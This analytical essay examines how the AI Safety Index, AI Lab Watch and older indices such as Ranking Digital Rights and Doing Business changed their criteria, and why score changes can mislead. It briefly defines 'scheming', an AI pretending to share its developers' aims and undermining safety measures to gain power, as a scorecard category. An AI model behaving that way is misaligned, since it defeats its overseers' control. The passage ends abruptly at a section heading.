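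Two of the nine indicators in current harms are new. Suppose a company deserves a C on the seven old indicators and fails both new ones. A reviewer who weighs all nine equally gives it 1.56 in current harms instead of 2.0, and if every reviewer does the same, its overall score falls by 0.07. Reviewers can give the new indicators more weight, but the grades limit how much more they could have given.

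The Winter grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the two-page summary of that edition. Each letter grade covers a band of scores (a D+ is anything from 1.3 up to 1.7), so the effect of each change on the overall score is known only as a range.

| Company | Current harms, Winter 2025 | Current harms, Summer 2026 | Effect on overall score | Actual change in overall score |
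|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | 0 to +0.12 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C− | C | 0 to +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | −0.05 to +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | −0.17 to −0.05 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D | C− | +0.07 to +0.17 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | C− | 0 to +0.12 | −0.11 |
| xAI | F | F | −0.12 to +0.12 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D− | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.55 |

Grades in the current harms domain rose for four companies and fell for two, although both additions to the list concern harm or the risk of it. Meta's and Z.ai's grades in this domain moved in the opposite direction from their overall scores. xAI lost at least 0.40 points in the other five domains, and DeepSeek lost at least 0.38.

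Grades shifted most in risk assessment, falling for six of the eight companies on the same six indicators as before. In the previous edition, scores in that domain had risen by an average of 0.84 points, also on an unchanged list. Two large swings in opposite directions within a year are hard to explain by the companies' conduct alone. DeepSeek's overall score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47 over the same period, during which it published no safety framework.

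### What reviewers made of the new indicators

The incidents indicator covers publicly reported cases of serious harm, or potential harm, involving a company's AI products, and how the company responded. Meta's grade is the one this indicator most likely lowered. Meta's flagship, Muse Spark, had no results on any of the four safety benchmarks, so reviewers had evidence on only five of the nine indicators, two of which were new. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding in New Mexico.

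That verdict fits awkwardly in an AI safety index. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and before the trial Meta had asked the court to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The grading sheet also cites allegations in court filings that Meta gave minors access to romantic chatbot companions, and these would fit the indicator better. Meta says the state's account is inaccurate.

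The evidence on OpenAI is at least as serious. It includes lawsuits over a suicide and an overdose, and a mass shooting in Canada by a user whose account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier without telling the police. Yet OpenAI's grade rose from C− to C. Reviewers had probably already counted such cases in Winter 2025, when no indicator covered them, so for OpenAI the new indicator may mainly have made explicit something they were already grading.

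The military indicator seems to have had less effect. The institute lists the industry's turn to military work among its key findings, but reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported but unconfirmed link to a strike on a school in Iran. They also praised its firm limits on uses such as domestic surveillance, and Anthropic's grade went up.

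Any penalty for military work would also have appeared in the wrong year. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons in February 2025, all well before the Winter 2025 edition's cut-off in November. A lower grade in Summer 2026 would look like a recent decline, although reviewers could have given it a year earlier if they had been asked about military work. Some of the incidents are also old, such as a 2024 lawsuit over the chatbot company Character.AI that names Google. Back-scoring would be fairly simple, because most of the facts were public when the Winter panel met.

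The sheet on incidents also lists survey answers about emergency response under Alibaba Cloud, including a tested ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours, although Alibaba did not answer the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did answer and which the institute credits with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". If so, reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's preparations.

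### Arrows in the grade trend row

In the scorecard's "Grade Trend" row, an arrow beside a company's Winter grade means its new grade is higher or lower. Five of the eight companies have an arrow. The last column of this table shows which arrows would remain if the institute rounded scores to the nearest grade instead of rounding down.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Printed trend | Trend with rounding to nearest |
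|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | None | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Down | None |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | None | None |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up | Up |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | Down | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | None | None |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Down | Down |
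| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Down | Down |

OpenAI has an arrow because its score fell below the grade boundary at 2.3. The drop was 0.03, less than half of Google DeepMind's, but Google DeepMind has no arrow because its 2.01 is still a C. If three reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company by a single step, the overall score falls by about 0.02, so two such decisions could account for OpenAI's decline. The institute also seems to have been unsure of the grade, since OpenAI has a C on its scorecard, which Axios repeated, but 2.28 is listed as a C+ in the results chapter of the full report.

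Anthropic's overall score barely changed, although its grade changed in all six domains. It rose by one step in four domains, fell by one step in information sharing, and fell from B to C+ in risk assessment. A stable average therefore doesn't show that reviewers judged the company the same way in both editions.

Z.ai's fall of 0.24 is larger than OpenAI's but ordinary for Z.ai, whose score moved by about half a point in both 2025 editions. The declines at xAI and DeepSeek are large under either rounding rule, but their failing grades depend on the rule, because an F covers every score below 0.7, a band about twice as wide as any other. With rounding to the nearest grade, both companies would get a D−, and Mistral, at 0.33, would be the only one of the nine to fail. The institute's finding that the United States, China and Europe each have one failing company would then no longer hold.

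Meta's score rose by 0.22, but it would have finished fourth even with its old score of 1.10. In Winter 2025, the companies below the top three were xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in that order (Fortune, 2025). All of these except Meta then fell below 0.9. Meta's higher rank is therefore not evidence of better conduct, though its higher score might be.

### What else changed

The institute describes the panel as largely unchanged. Six of its seven members also served in Winter, but two of the eight Winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, are no longer on it, and Robert Trager of the University of Oxford is new. If three people grade a domain, replacing one with someone who grades a full letter lower would reduce the domain score by 0.33 and the overall score by 0.06, twice as much as OpenAI's score fell.

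The institute also reworded two survey questions, which now ask what financial, governance or commercial ties each outside evaluator has with the company. More detailed answers can lower a grade even if the ties haven't changed. Reviewers had faulted Google DeepMind in the Winter edition for paying its evaluators, and this time they raised the same objection to OpenAI. The questions relate to two of the six risk assessment indicators, so the rewording may help explain why OpenAI fell from B to C+ in that domain. OpenAI still took the lead in risk assessment because Anthropic fell further.

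Five companies answered the survey, as in Winter, but this time Meta did and xAI did not. If a reviewer weighs the ten information sharing indicators equally, losing full credit for answering lowers a company's domain score by 0.4 and its overall score by 0.07. The loss of evidence could matter more, because 16 of the survey's 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, which three of the four governance indicators cover. xAI fell from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing, while Meta rose in both.

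These changes are consistent with survey answers raising grades, but two companies are too few to test this well, and DeepSeek, which did not answer in either edition, fell slightly further than xAI. xAI also chose not to answer, and a reader might reasonably count that as a decline in transparency. It is much weaker evidence about whether xAI's treatment of whistleblowers got worse.

The evidence sheets now describe three US state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, alongside the EU's Code of Practice and Chinese law. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and to say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The institute says that the laws are context and set no grading thresholds. But a reviewer who has just read that the law requires such a summary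 may give a company less credit for publishing one. Background material can affect grades, and the section on Chinese law probably raised some in the Winter edition.

That section is still in the sheets, but the Chinese companies' scores fell. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for risk assessment, after grades between D and D+ in Winter. Reviewers commented that all three ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. The reviewers may have become less willing to give credit for that environment. The companies also gave them little to grade, as none of the three described testing whether its flagship model could help with biological or chemical weapons.

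The benchmark results for current harms are all new. The institute collected them in May 2026 for the latest models, and they probably explain the better grades for Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai had the highest score of any company on AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, and Alibaba had the highest on HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford.

These results have problems that could affect later comparisons:

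- The models differ between sheets. The risk assessment sheet for xAI covers Grok 4.1, the sheet on fine-tuning covers Grok 4.2 and the benchmarks cover Grok 4.3, so xAI's grades do not describe a single flagship.
- Google DeepMind's HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out a score of 0.00 on the test for social bias. With the zero included it would be 0.70, the second lowest. A score of exactly zero suggests a failed test run, which would be a good reason to exclude it, but the sheet doesn't explain the omission.
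- Alibaba has no result on one of the six tests from the Center for AI Safety, which measures resistance to attacks on AI agents. The institute averaged the other five. DeepSeek and xAI both did very badly on the missing test, and a similar result would have put Alibaba's average behind DeepSeek's.

### The weakened pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each published some commitment to pause if their systems approached specified levels of danger. The clearest change in the companies' own conduct is that all four have since weakened or voided these commitments, according to the institute.

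| Company | What happened to the commitment | Safety frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A promise to pause alone became a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Requirements can be adjusted in response to competitors' behaviour | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | The pause commitments in earlier versions are effectively void | C+ | C |
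| Meta | The commitments are weaker than before | D+ | C− |

Anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new versions of the published commitments, so it does not depend on the list of indicators, the panel or the survey. A reader who thinks pausing alone would be pointless, because competitors would carry on, can accept that the commitments changed and disagree with the institute only about whether the change was bad.

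The safety framework grades hardly reflect this change. Two of the four companies got a better grade, and only Google DeepMind got a worse one. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic's grade rose by one step and is the highest in the domain. None of the domain's four indicators is specifically about pausing. They reward detail on how a company identifies, measures, treats and governs risk, and Anthropic's new framework has a lot of it, including outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers could therefore give more credit for a fuller document while objecting to the removal of its most demanding promise.

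In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither committed to stopping first.

xAI's image scandal is another change in conduct that the scores could not record. Researchers found that its Grok model had created about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, of which around 23,000 depicted children. xAI already had an F for current harms, so its grade had no room to fall.

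### Mistral's entry and the next edition

The institute added Mistral under a rule that the index should include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The headline average fell from 1.56 to 1.27, which splits as follows:

−0.28 = −0.16 (matched companies) − 0.12 (Mistral)

Mistral's entry therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the fall. Its complaint that the method penalises open models is partly right. The fine-tuning indicator counts against any company that releases its model's weights without safeguards that resist tampering. But companies also earn credit on the privacy indicator for releasing weights, because people can run an open model on their own computers without sending their data to the company.

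By early October 2026 the Future of Life Institute had not published a Winter 2026 edition. It has said it wants future editions to cover more companies and regions, and to include harms that are harder to measure, such as damage to education or to people's independence of thought. The current harms domain is therefore likely to change again, and a new series starting with its nine indicators may last only one edition.

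DeepSeek may also leave the index. It had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for the index in April, but the institute kept it for "one additional iteration" because of the company's continued investment. If the next edition dropped DeepSeek and every other score stayed the same, the headline average would still rise by 0.10.

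## AI Lab Watch: one author, revised continuously

Unlike the AI Safety Index, AI Lab Watch kept no record of companies' previous scores, because Stein-Perlman overwrote them on a single web page. Copies of the page from July and September 2025 survive, and 13 of the 35 category scores in both differ. All four scores that fell are in the same category, which suggests that he changed how he scored that category.

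### The 2024 scorecard and its replacement

Judging by discussion after its launch, the 2024 scorecard rated companies on risk assessment, deployment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend). One criterion, as Stein-Perlman described it, was whether companies let third parties test their models for dangerous capabilities.

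The May 2025 redesign has seven categories. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, the AI Lab Watch blog's version of the announcement, Stein-Perlman says the new content is up to date and better than the old, and that he likes being able to click through to the details. He did not explain why he chose these categories or their weights.

The risk assessment category kept its name and now carries the most weight, 27%. Internal governance, which had given credit for whistleblower policies, is no longer a category. A new category, with 21% of the weight, covers scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims and undermines safety measures to gain power. The old scorecard spread this concern more widely, and one critic complained in 2024 that work on supervising advanced models in effect earned points three times.

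Some of the changes match criticism from 2024. Readers objected that the deployment criteria included particular safeguards even for models too weak to be dangerous. Stein-Perlman agreed but doubted that fixing this would change any company's score. The new misuse category covers whether companies are preparing safeguards for when models could enable catastrophic harm. Another reader had asked for a row on transparency, and the new scorecard has one on sharing information about risks.

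The security category shows how new criteria can change a ranking. In 2024, several readers thought the scorecard underrated Google, which has protected valuable systems for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has. Stein-Perlman replied that he shared this impression but could not find objective criteria that would capture it from public information. The narrower 2025 category scores companies on whether they are preparing to protect their models from the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. In July 2025, Google DeepMind led with 5%, ahead of Anthropic with 3% and OpenAI with zero. Google could have reached first place without improving its security.

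The overall ranking changed too. A reader of the 2024 version described OpenAI and Anthropic as its "least-bad options", but in July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 21% and OpenAI 17%. OpenAI's lower position may partly reflect its conduct, because soon after AI Lab Watch launched, OpenAI lost its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The redesign could also have caused the drop. The AI Safety Index put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind in the same month, so the order of the two companies depends on the criteria.

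### What can move a number on an edited page

AI Lab Watch assigns a weight to each of its seven categories and to each criterion within them. According to AI Lab Watch, the weights reflect how important an item "currently" is for safety and how informative the criteria are. Stein-Perlman therefore meant the weights to change as circumstances did, and a company's score could change solely because the weights had.

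Scheming and extreme security together make up a third of the total weight, and no company scored above 8% in either. Moving weight away from them would raise almost every company's total. If Stein-Perlman had moved ten percentage points of weight from scheming to risk assessment in July 2025, Anthropic would have gained 4.1 points, OpenAI 3.0 and Google DeepMind 2.1, with no change in their practices. The homepage lists the category weights, so a reader with an earlier copy could spot the change. A change in the weights of the criteria within a category would be harder to find, because the homepage shows only the category score.

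Even the rounding of overall scores seems to have changed. In 2024, Stein-Perlman thought his site was probably rounding down and should round to the nearest whole number. It seems to have been doing that by July 2025, when Meta's category scores worked out to 4.6 and its overall score appeared as 5. The old rule would probably have given 4.

An unchanged score is just as hard to interpret. The company may have done nothing new, or Stein-Perlman may not have looked at it again. He described the redesigned scorecard as "now up-to-date", which implies that the old one was out of date, so old scores may have stood for months after the facts had changed.

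### July and September 2025

The July figures come from a saved copy of the homepage, marked as up to date on 13 July. The September figures come from an unofficial copy of the page that Stein-Perlman left online when he stopped maintaining it. Arrows mark changed scores.

| Category (weight in July) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (27%) | 44 | 29 | 32 → 34 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 6 |
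| Scheming risk prevention (21%) | 3 → 4 | 8 | 2 → 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research (14%) | 68 → 70 | 56 → 52 | 37 → 35 | 28 → 25 | 0 |
| Misuse prevention (12%) | 12 → 14 | 4 | 5 → 9 | 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Preparation for extreme security (12%) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Microsoft's score for boosting safety research also fell, from 15 to 13, and DeepSeek's scores did not change. The other two categories, planning and sharing information about risks, make up the remaining 14% of the weight. The totals below assume that those two categories and all the weights stayed as they were in July.

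Google DeepMind's total works out to 21.0 in July and 20.5 in September. The whole drop comes from its score for boosting safety research, which fell four points and, at a weight of 14%, lowers the total by 0.56. That would change the displayed total from 21 to 20.

The loss is hard to explain by the companies' conduct. The category gives credit for doing and publishing research on extreme risks, and for helping outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models. Companies rarely withdraw published research. They can end a mentoring scheme or cut off access, but it would be a coincidence if Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all done so in the same two months. Stein-Perlman could have produced the same pattern by giving more weight to a criterion on which Anthropic did well and these four did badly, or by reassessing all the companies' recent research more strictly.

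The companies' conduct better explains the rise in misuse prevention scores. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* says that OpenAI and "especially" Anthropic gave a reasonable outline of how they block dangerous requests about biology and decent evidence that their safeguards hold up, while Google DeepMind published almost no information about its own. In the scorecard, OpenAI gained four points in this category, Anthropic two and Google DeepMind none. Anthropic's gain may have been smaller because it had already earned some of the credit by July.

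Meta's and xAI's risk assessment scores both rose from 1 to 6, which adds about 1.4 points to each company's total. Both companies may have published something new that met the same criterion, or Stein-Perlman may have begun to accept something they had published earlier.

Together these changes cut Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI from 3.6 points to 2.1. OpenAI's higher scores in risk assessment, misuse and scheming account for 1.2 points of the narrowing. The other 0.3 points, about a fifth of OpenAI's apparent gain on Google DeepMind, come from the research category, where the scoring probably changed. Both companies lost points there, and Google DeepMind lost more.

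### The record of changes

Stein-Perlman's blog is the nearest thing to a changelog. Some of its posts from May 2024 to June 2025 announce the redesign and new pages on companies' commitments, integrity and policy advocacy. Others discuss events that could have affected scores, such as Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite of its safety policy and OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its own. None of the titles mentions a change to a score or a weight.

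The blog still helps explain why he held an opinion. He summed up OpenAI's new framework as "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", which is more informative than a change of a point or two would be. But the blog doesn't show how much credit he gave for "clearly better", or whether he updated the scorecard that week. He also published nothing on it between early November 2024 and mid-April 2025, so there isn't even indirect evidence of what changed in those five months.

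### One person's judgement

A single author has some advantages over a panel. One person applies the same standard to all the companies, and nobody joins or leaves between updates. Readers can also ask the person who set a score to defend it. In 2024 a reader argued that OpenAI deserved credit for promising 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, and that this could be a small share by 2027 because companies' use of computing power was growing fast. Outsiders cannot get this kind of answer from the AI Safety Index because its individual grades are confidential.

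The scorecard's critics mostly objected to the numbers. Stein-Perlman himself wrote when he announced the redesign that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why, then, the site had so many of them. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that a more cautious design would lose. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, found them useful for showing readers where companies differ most.

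Anders Lindström called it silly to base percentages on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The total is a weighted average, so Anthropic's 27% means that it earned about a quarter of the credit available for the actions on Stein-Perlman's list, not that it is 27% safe. Most of the list concerns what companies should do before AI becomes much more dangerous, so low scores are expected, and the differences between companies' scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

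Other comments concerned whose judgement the scores reflected. One critic at the launch thought the site claimed to cover extreme risks in general but mostly scored the risk of losing control of AI. Another reader found nothing on the site about the author's credentials. In a comment on the 2025 announcement, a third admitted confusing Stein-Perlman with Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, the highest-scoring company. Stein-Perlman had said at the launch that he had no affiliation with any organisation, but because the scorecard has a single author, a misunderstanding about who he is affects how readers see all of it.

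AI Lab Watch also has no second grader. The Stanford team's two researchers disagreed on about 15% of their decisions in 2023 and 2024, even though each was a yes or no on a written criterion. Stein-Perlman's scores are percentages and involve more judgement, so a second grader would probably have disagreed with him often, and nobody can now estimate by how much.

His openness is a stronger argument for the scorecard than his consistency. Consistency supports comparisons between companies scored on the same day, but it does much less to support comparisons between scores from different dates, because he replaced all his criteria after thirteen months.

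### The end of updates

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman added a notice to the homepage saying that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason there. When he launched the site, he planned to keep it up to date, but said that, depending on feedback, he would either keep spending most of his time on it or mostly drop it.

Stein-Perlman's comments from 2024 suggest why he might have lost interest. He wrote that he had hoped to attract attention, but realised some weeks before the launch that he wouldn't. He thought a project with a better chance would need more widely acceptable criteria, the backing of a credible organisation and recognised experts scoring by a set process. He expected someone else to build one soon. The AI Safety Index, which appeared seven months later and has since drawn on his research tracker, fits that description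 well. Whether its success influenced his decision to stop is a guess.

AI Lab Watch's frozen scores reflect what its author knew about seven companies up to September 2025 and the weights he thought right at the time. They leave out everything since, including the weakened pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Comparing them with a 2026 grade from another index would not show whether a company had improved.

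The significance of some scores also depends on how soon more capable AI arrives. Stein-Perlman scored companies on whether they were preparing for models that could enable catastrophic harm and for AI that greatly speeds up research. A company that had made few preparations in September 2025 might have had years to catch up, or only months. A score of 3% becomes a more serious failing as such AI gets closer, even though the score on the page won't change.

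The notice also appears beside older text in which Stein-Perlman says he tracks what AI companies are doing, so a hurried reader could think the scores are current. If he hands the site to someone else, the new author could keep his criteria and weights but would still have to use their own judgement for most of the scores. That would create a second break in the series, and readers could not tell from the homepage alone where it was.

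## How older indices outside AI handled changed criteria

Stein-Perlman replaced all his criteria without re-grading anyone's earlier conduct, so his old and new scores can't form a single series. Indices in other fields have dealt with changing criteria for longer, and three of them took different approaches. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on disclosure, recalculated each company's change using only the questions it hadn't changed. The World Bank kept ranking countries in its Doing Business reports while changing the method, and economists recalculated the ranks and showed how much the changes had moved them. Transparency International declared a break in its Corruption Perceptions Index in 2012 and warned readers not to compare scores from before and after it.

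The first approach measured change best. In all three cases, many readers still compared the raw numbers, and at times the publishers did too.

### Ranking Digital Rights and its new questions on algorithms

Ranking Digital Rights is the closest precedent for the AI indices because it also grades companies on what they tell the public. Since 2015 the nonprofit has scored large internet and telecommunications companies from 0 to 100 on their policies affecting users' freedom of expression and privacy. Each indicator consists of narrow questions called elements, which earn full, partial or no credit, and a company's total is the average across all indicators. According to the nonprofit's *2020 RDR Index methodology*, companies see draft results, but the researchers change a score only if the company points to a public document that supports the change.

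Ranking Digital Rights has alternated between changing its criteria and keeping them the same. In 2017 it revised its 2015 criteria and increased the number of companies from 16 to 22. In 2018 it applied the same method to the same 22 companies so that it could track trends. In 2019 it changed only two of its 35 indicators and kept the comparison with 2018, according to its *Year-on-year comparison 2019*.

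The 2020 edition changed much more. It had 58 indicators, including new ones on targeted advertising and on algorithms that select or remove content. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Summary of revisions* (2020), the team began work on the indicators in January 2019, collected comments from more than 90 outside experts, tested the draft indicators and published the test results in March 2020. It then published the full draft for another round of comments and released the final list in June, three months before the cut-off date for evidence.

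The summary separates structural revisions, which reorganise questions without changing the standard, from substantive ones, which change what companies have to disclose. A structural revision can still change a score, because the total is an average of indicators. The 2019 list had one indicator on human rights due diligence, which is whether a company checks how its business might harm people's rights. The 2020 list had five. If every indicator applied to a company, the topic's share of the total rose from about 3% to about 9%. Companies did worst on this topic, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Companies are improving in principle, but failing in practice*.

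One substantive revision took credit away from companies whose practices had not changed. Until 2020, members of the Global Network Initiative, a body in which companies work with human rights groups, investors and academics, automatically got full marks for consulting outsiders. The initiative deals mainly with government demands, and the revised indicator covers more than that, so membership alone was no longer enough for full marks. Google and Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, were both members.

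### Why the leaders lost most

Adding indicators affects a company's average in the same way as adding companies affects a headline average. If the old scores stay the same, the change in the total is:

change in total = share of indicators that are new × (average on the new indicators − average on the old ones)

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 23 of the extra indicators in 2020 covered new subjects. They would make up 40% of the list. A company that averaged 60 on the old indicators and 20 on the new ones would lose 16 points. A company that averaged 20 on both would lose nothing, even though the two disclosed equally little about the new subjects.

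The actual results followed this pattern. Scores fell most for companies that had previously scored highest, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and AT&T, while Baidu and the telecommunications companies Etisalat and Axiata gained points overall. Ranking Digital Rights cautioned that these three still disclosed much less than the companies that had lost points. Twitter, which did comparatively well on the new questions, came first among the internet companies with 53 points.

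### Counting only the unchanged questions

Ranking Digital Rights removed every new or revised indicator and element from the 2020 results to separate changes in companies' behaviour from the effects of its own revisions. It then compared each remaining item with the same item in 2019 and calculated how many points each company had gained or lost on those items alone. Its *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?* reports that 22 of the 24 companies in both editions improved, while Google and AT&T declined.

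Comparing elements, the individual questions within each indicator, keeps more of the evidence than comparing whole indicators. The 2020 edition split the indicator on outside requests to remove content into one for government demands and one for private requests. A comparison of whole indicators would have to drop both, but a question that kept its wording can still be matched with its earlier version, even if it now falls under a different indicator.

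Telefónica's totals show how much the raw score can differ from this comparison. The 2019 and 2020 totals come from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that keeps profiles of companies. The 2026 total comes from Altiorem's *The 2026 Telco giants edition*. The 2022 total must be the same, because Ranking Digital Rights writes that the final score did not change between the 2022 and 2026 editions.

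| Edition | Telefónica's total | Its disclosure compared with the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57 | Not compared here |
| 2020 | 49 | Better on comparable questions |
| 2022 | 57 | No decline |
| 2026 | 57 | Slightly worse |

Telefónica's score fell eight points in a year when its disclosure improved, so the new and revised questions must have lowered its score by more than eight points. Telefónica did not do especially badly on the new subjects, since it and Vodafone were the only companies with an explicit commitment to respect human rights in their use of AI. Under the simplification above, a company that scored 57 on the old indicators would fall to 49 if it averaged 37 on the new ones.

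The 2026 score has the opposite problem, because a change in grading hid a change in conduct. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026), Telefónica disclosed slightly less than in 2022, but the researchers had also reassessed some of its earlier disclosures, as they do in every round of research. These adjustments offset the loss, so the total stayed at 57. Without the footnote that explains this, the score would suggest that nothing had changed.

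The comparison on unchanged questions has its own bias. Companies have had years to learn what earns credit on those questions, so they can improve on them more easily than on subjects the index has just added. Although 22 of 24 companies improved on the old questions, they weren't necessarily becoming more open about their business as a whole, much of which by 2020 depended on advertising systems they barely described. Ranking Digital Rights reported both results, which measure different things.

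### A fall of 13 points and a fall of 15

Google's total fell by more than 13 points in 2020, the largest drop of any company that year. The total for X, formerly Twitter, fell by 14.62 points between 2022 and 2025, but for very different reasons.

Google's score fell after the index added questions. It did decline on the unchanged questions, partly because it began requiring some users to show a government ID to open a developer account, which makes it harder to stay anonymous. But Ranking Digital Rights attributes the drop mainly to the new standards, which lowered companies' scores by five points on average. Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* also describes the company's 2020 result as "marginal progress overall". The actual change in Google's conduct was evidently small, since the same organisation described it as both a decline and progress.

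For its 2025 edition, Ranking Digital Rights kept the 2022 method and re-graded a small number of the 2022 scores under its refined criteria, so that the published changes would reflect only what companies had done. X was scored on the same indicators in both years. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022*, X's score fell because, after Elon Musk took the company private, it stopped disclosing how it oversees human rights and published no transparency reports for two years.

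X published a report in September 2024, after the August cut-off for evidence, so part of its decline is due to timing. X's decline is still far better evidence of worsening conduct than Google's, because the questions stayed the same and the researchers checked their earlier grading.

The same edition dropped Yahoo and added ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) explains that Yahoo, which had scored comparatively well, no longer fitted the selection rules because it was owned by private equity. Leaving out a strong company lowers the headline average, as it did when StarCoder's developers left the transparency index. The chart of changes avoids this effect because it covers only the 13 companies assessed in both years.

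### Who noticed the adjusted figures

Ranking Digital Rights published almost everything a careful reader would need, including the log of revisions, the adjusted comparison and an explanation of why most totals had fallen. But its newsletter *Why Google, Microsoft, and Facebook had the biggest score declines in 2020* (2021) opens with the drops at Google and Facebook, then attributes them to the companies' lack of oversight of advertising and algorithms before explaining that the standards were new. It doesn't mention that nearly every company had improved on the unchanged questions. Facebook's total fell more than 11 points from 57, even though the company had made marginal progress in all three of the index's categories.

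The explanation is partly fair, because the companies did disclose very little about algorithms. But they had probably disclosed very little the year before too, and a newsletter about the biggest "score declines" can lead readers to think that something got worse.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists Telefónica's scores of 57 and 49 one after the other, with nearly identical descriptions of the two editions. The most obvious difference is that the first covers 24 companies and the second 26. Telefónica also cited the headline figures when they were favourable, announcing in 2022 that it had improved by 8% on the previous edition, which matches the eight-point difference between 49 and 57.

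Altiorem's summary of the 2026 edition, however, does attribute the 2020 dip to new indicators. The warning reached at least some users, and it helped that Ranking Digital Rights was still repeating it six years later.

### Chile and the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank launched Doing Business in 2003 to compare how easy regulation makes it to run a business in different countries. It ranked about 190 countries on starting a company, registering property, paying taxes and similar tasks. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, write that Rwanda had a ministry devoted to improving its position, and that the Bank boasted of countries designing reforms around the ranking.

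Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th over the years, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian advocacy group. The published rank generally rose under a conservative president, Sebastián Piñera, and fell under a socialist one, Michelle Bachelet. A newly added measure lowered Chile's rank on paying taxes from 33rd in the world to 120th.

In January 2018 Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he no longer trusted how the Bank produced the ranking. He apologised to Chile and hinted that politics might have influenced the changes in method. Within days he retracted the hint and wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation in the published reports.

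Romer's calculation is more useful than his accusation. His website post *Doing Business* re-ranks countries using only the underlying variables available in all five reports from 2014 to 2018.

| Chile's rank, 2013 to 2017 | Places lost |
|---|---|
| Published ranking | 21 |
| Romer's ranking on fixed variables | 5 |

By these figures, about three-quarters of the fall came from the changes in method. Romer warned against relying on the exact numbers, because another researcher could choose different variables and get different ranks. His only general conclusion was that the fall is smaller when the method stays fixed.

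His table also shows why year-to-year comparisons need care even when the method is fixed. The Bank added no new measurements between 2016 and 2017, so for that year Romer could compare two fixed methods, the Bank's and his own. Chile rose in the Bank's ranking but fell in Romer's, because other countries improved more than it did on his variables. Romer attributed the disagreement to randomness in the data and advised readers to look for longer trends.

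Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, recreated the ranking from 2006 to 2018 using the same countries and method throughout. They concluded that the large swings in Chile's position came from the method, and that Chile's laws and policies had barely changed. For most of the other countries they checked, the gap between the published and recreated ranks was much smaller. This matters for the charge of bias because a ranking can be fairly stable for most countries and still be badly wrong about one, and finding that country requires recalculating every rank.

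### The Bank's defence

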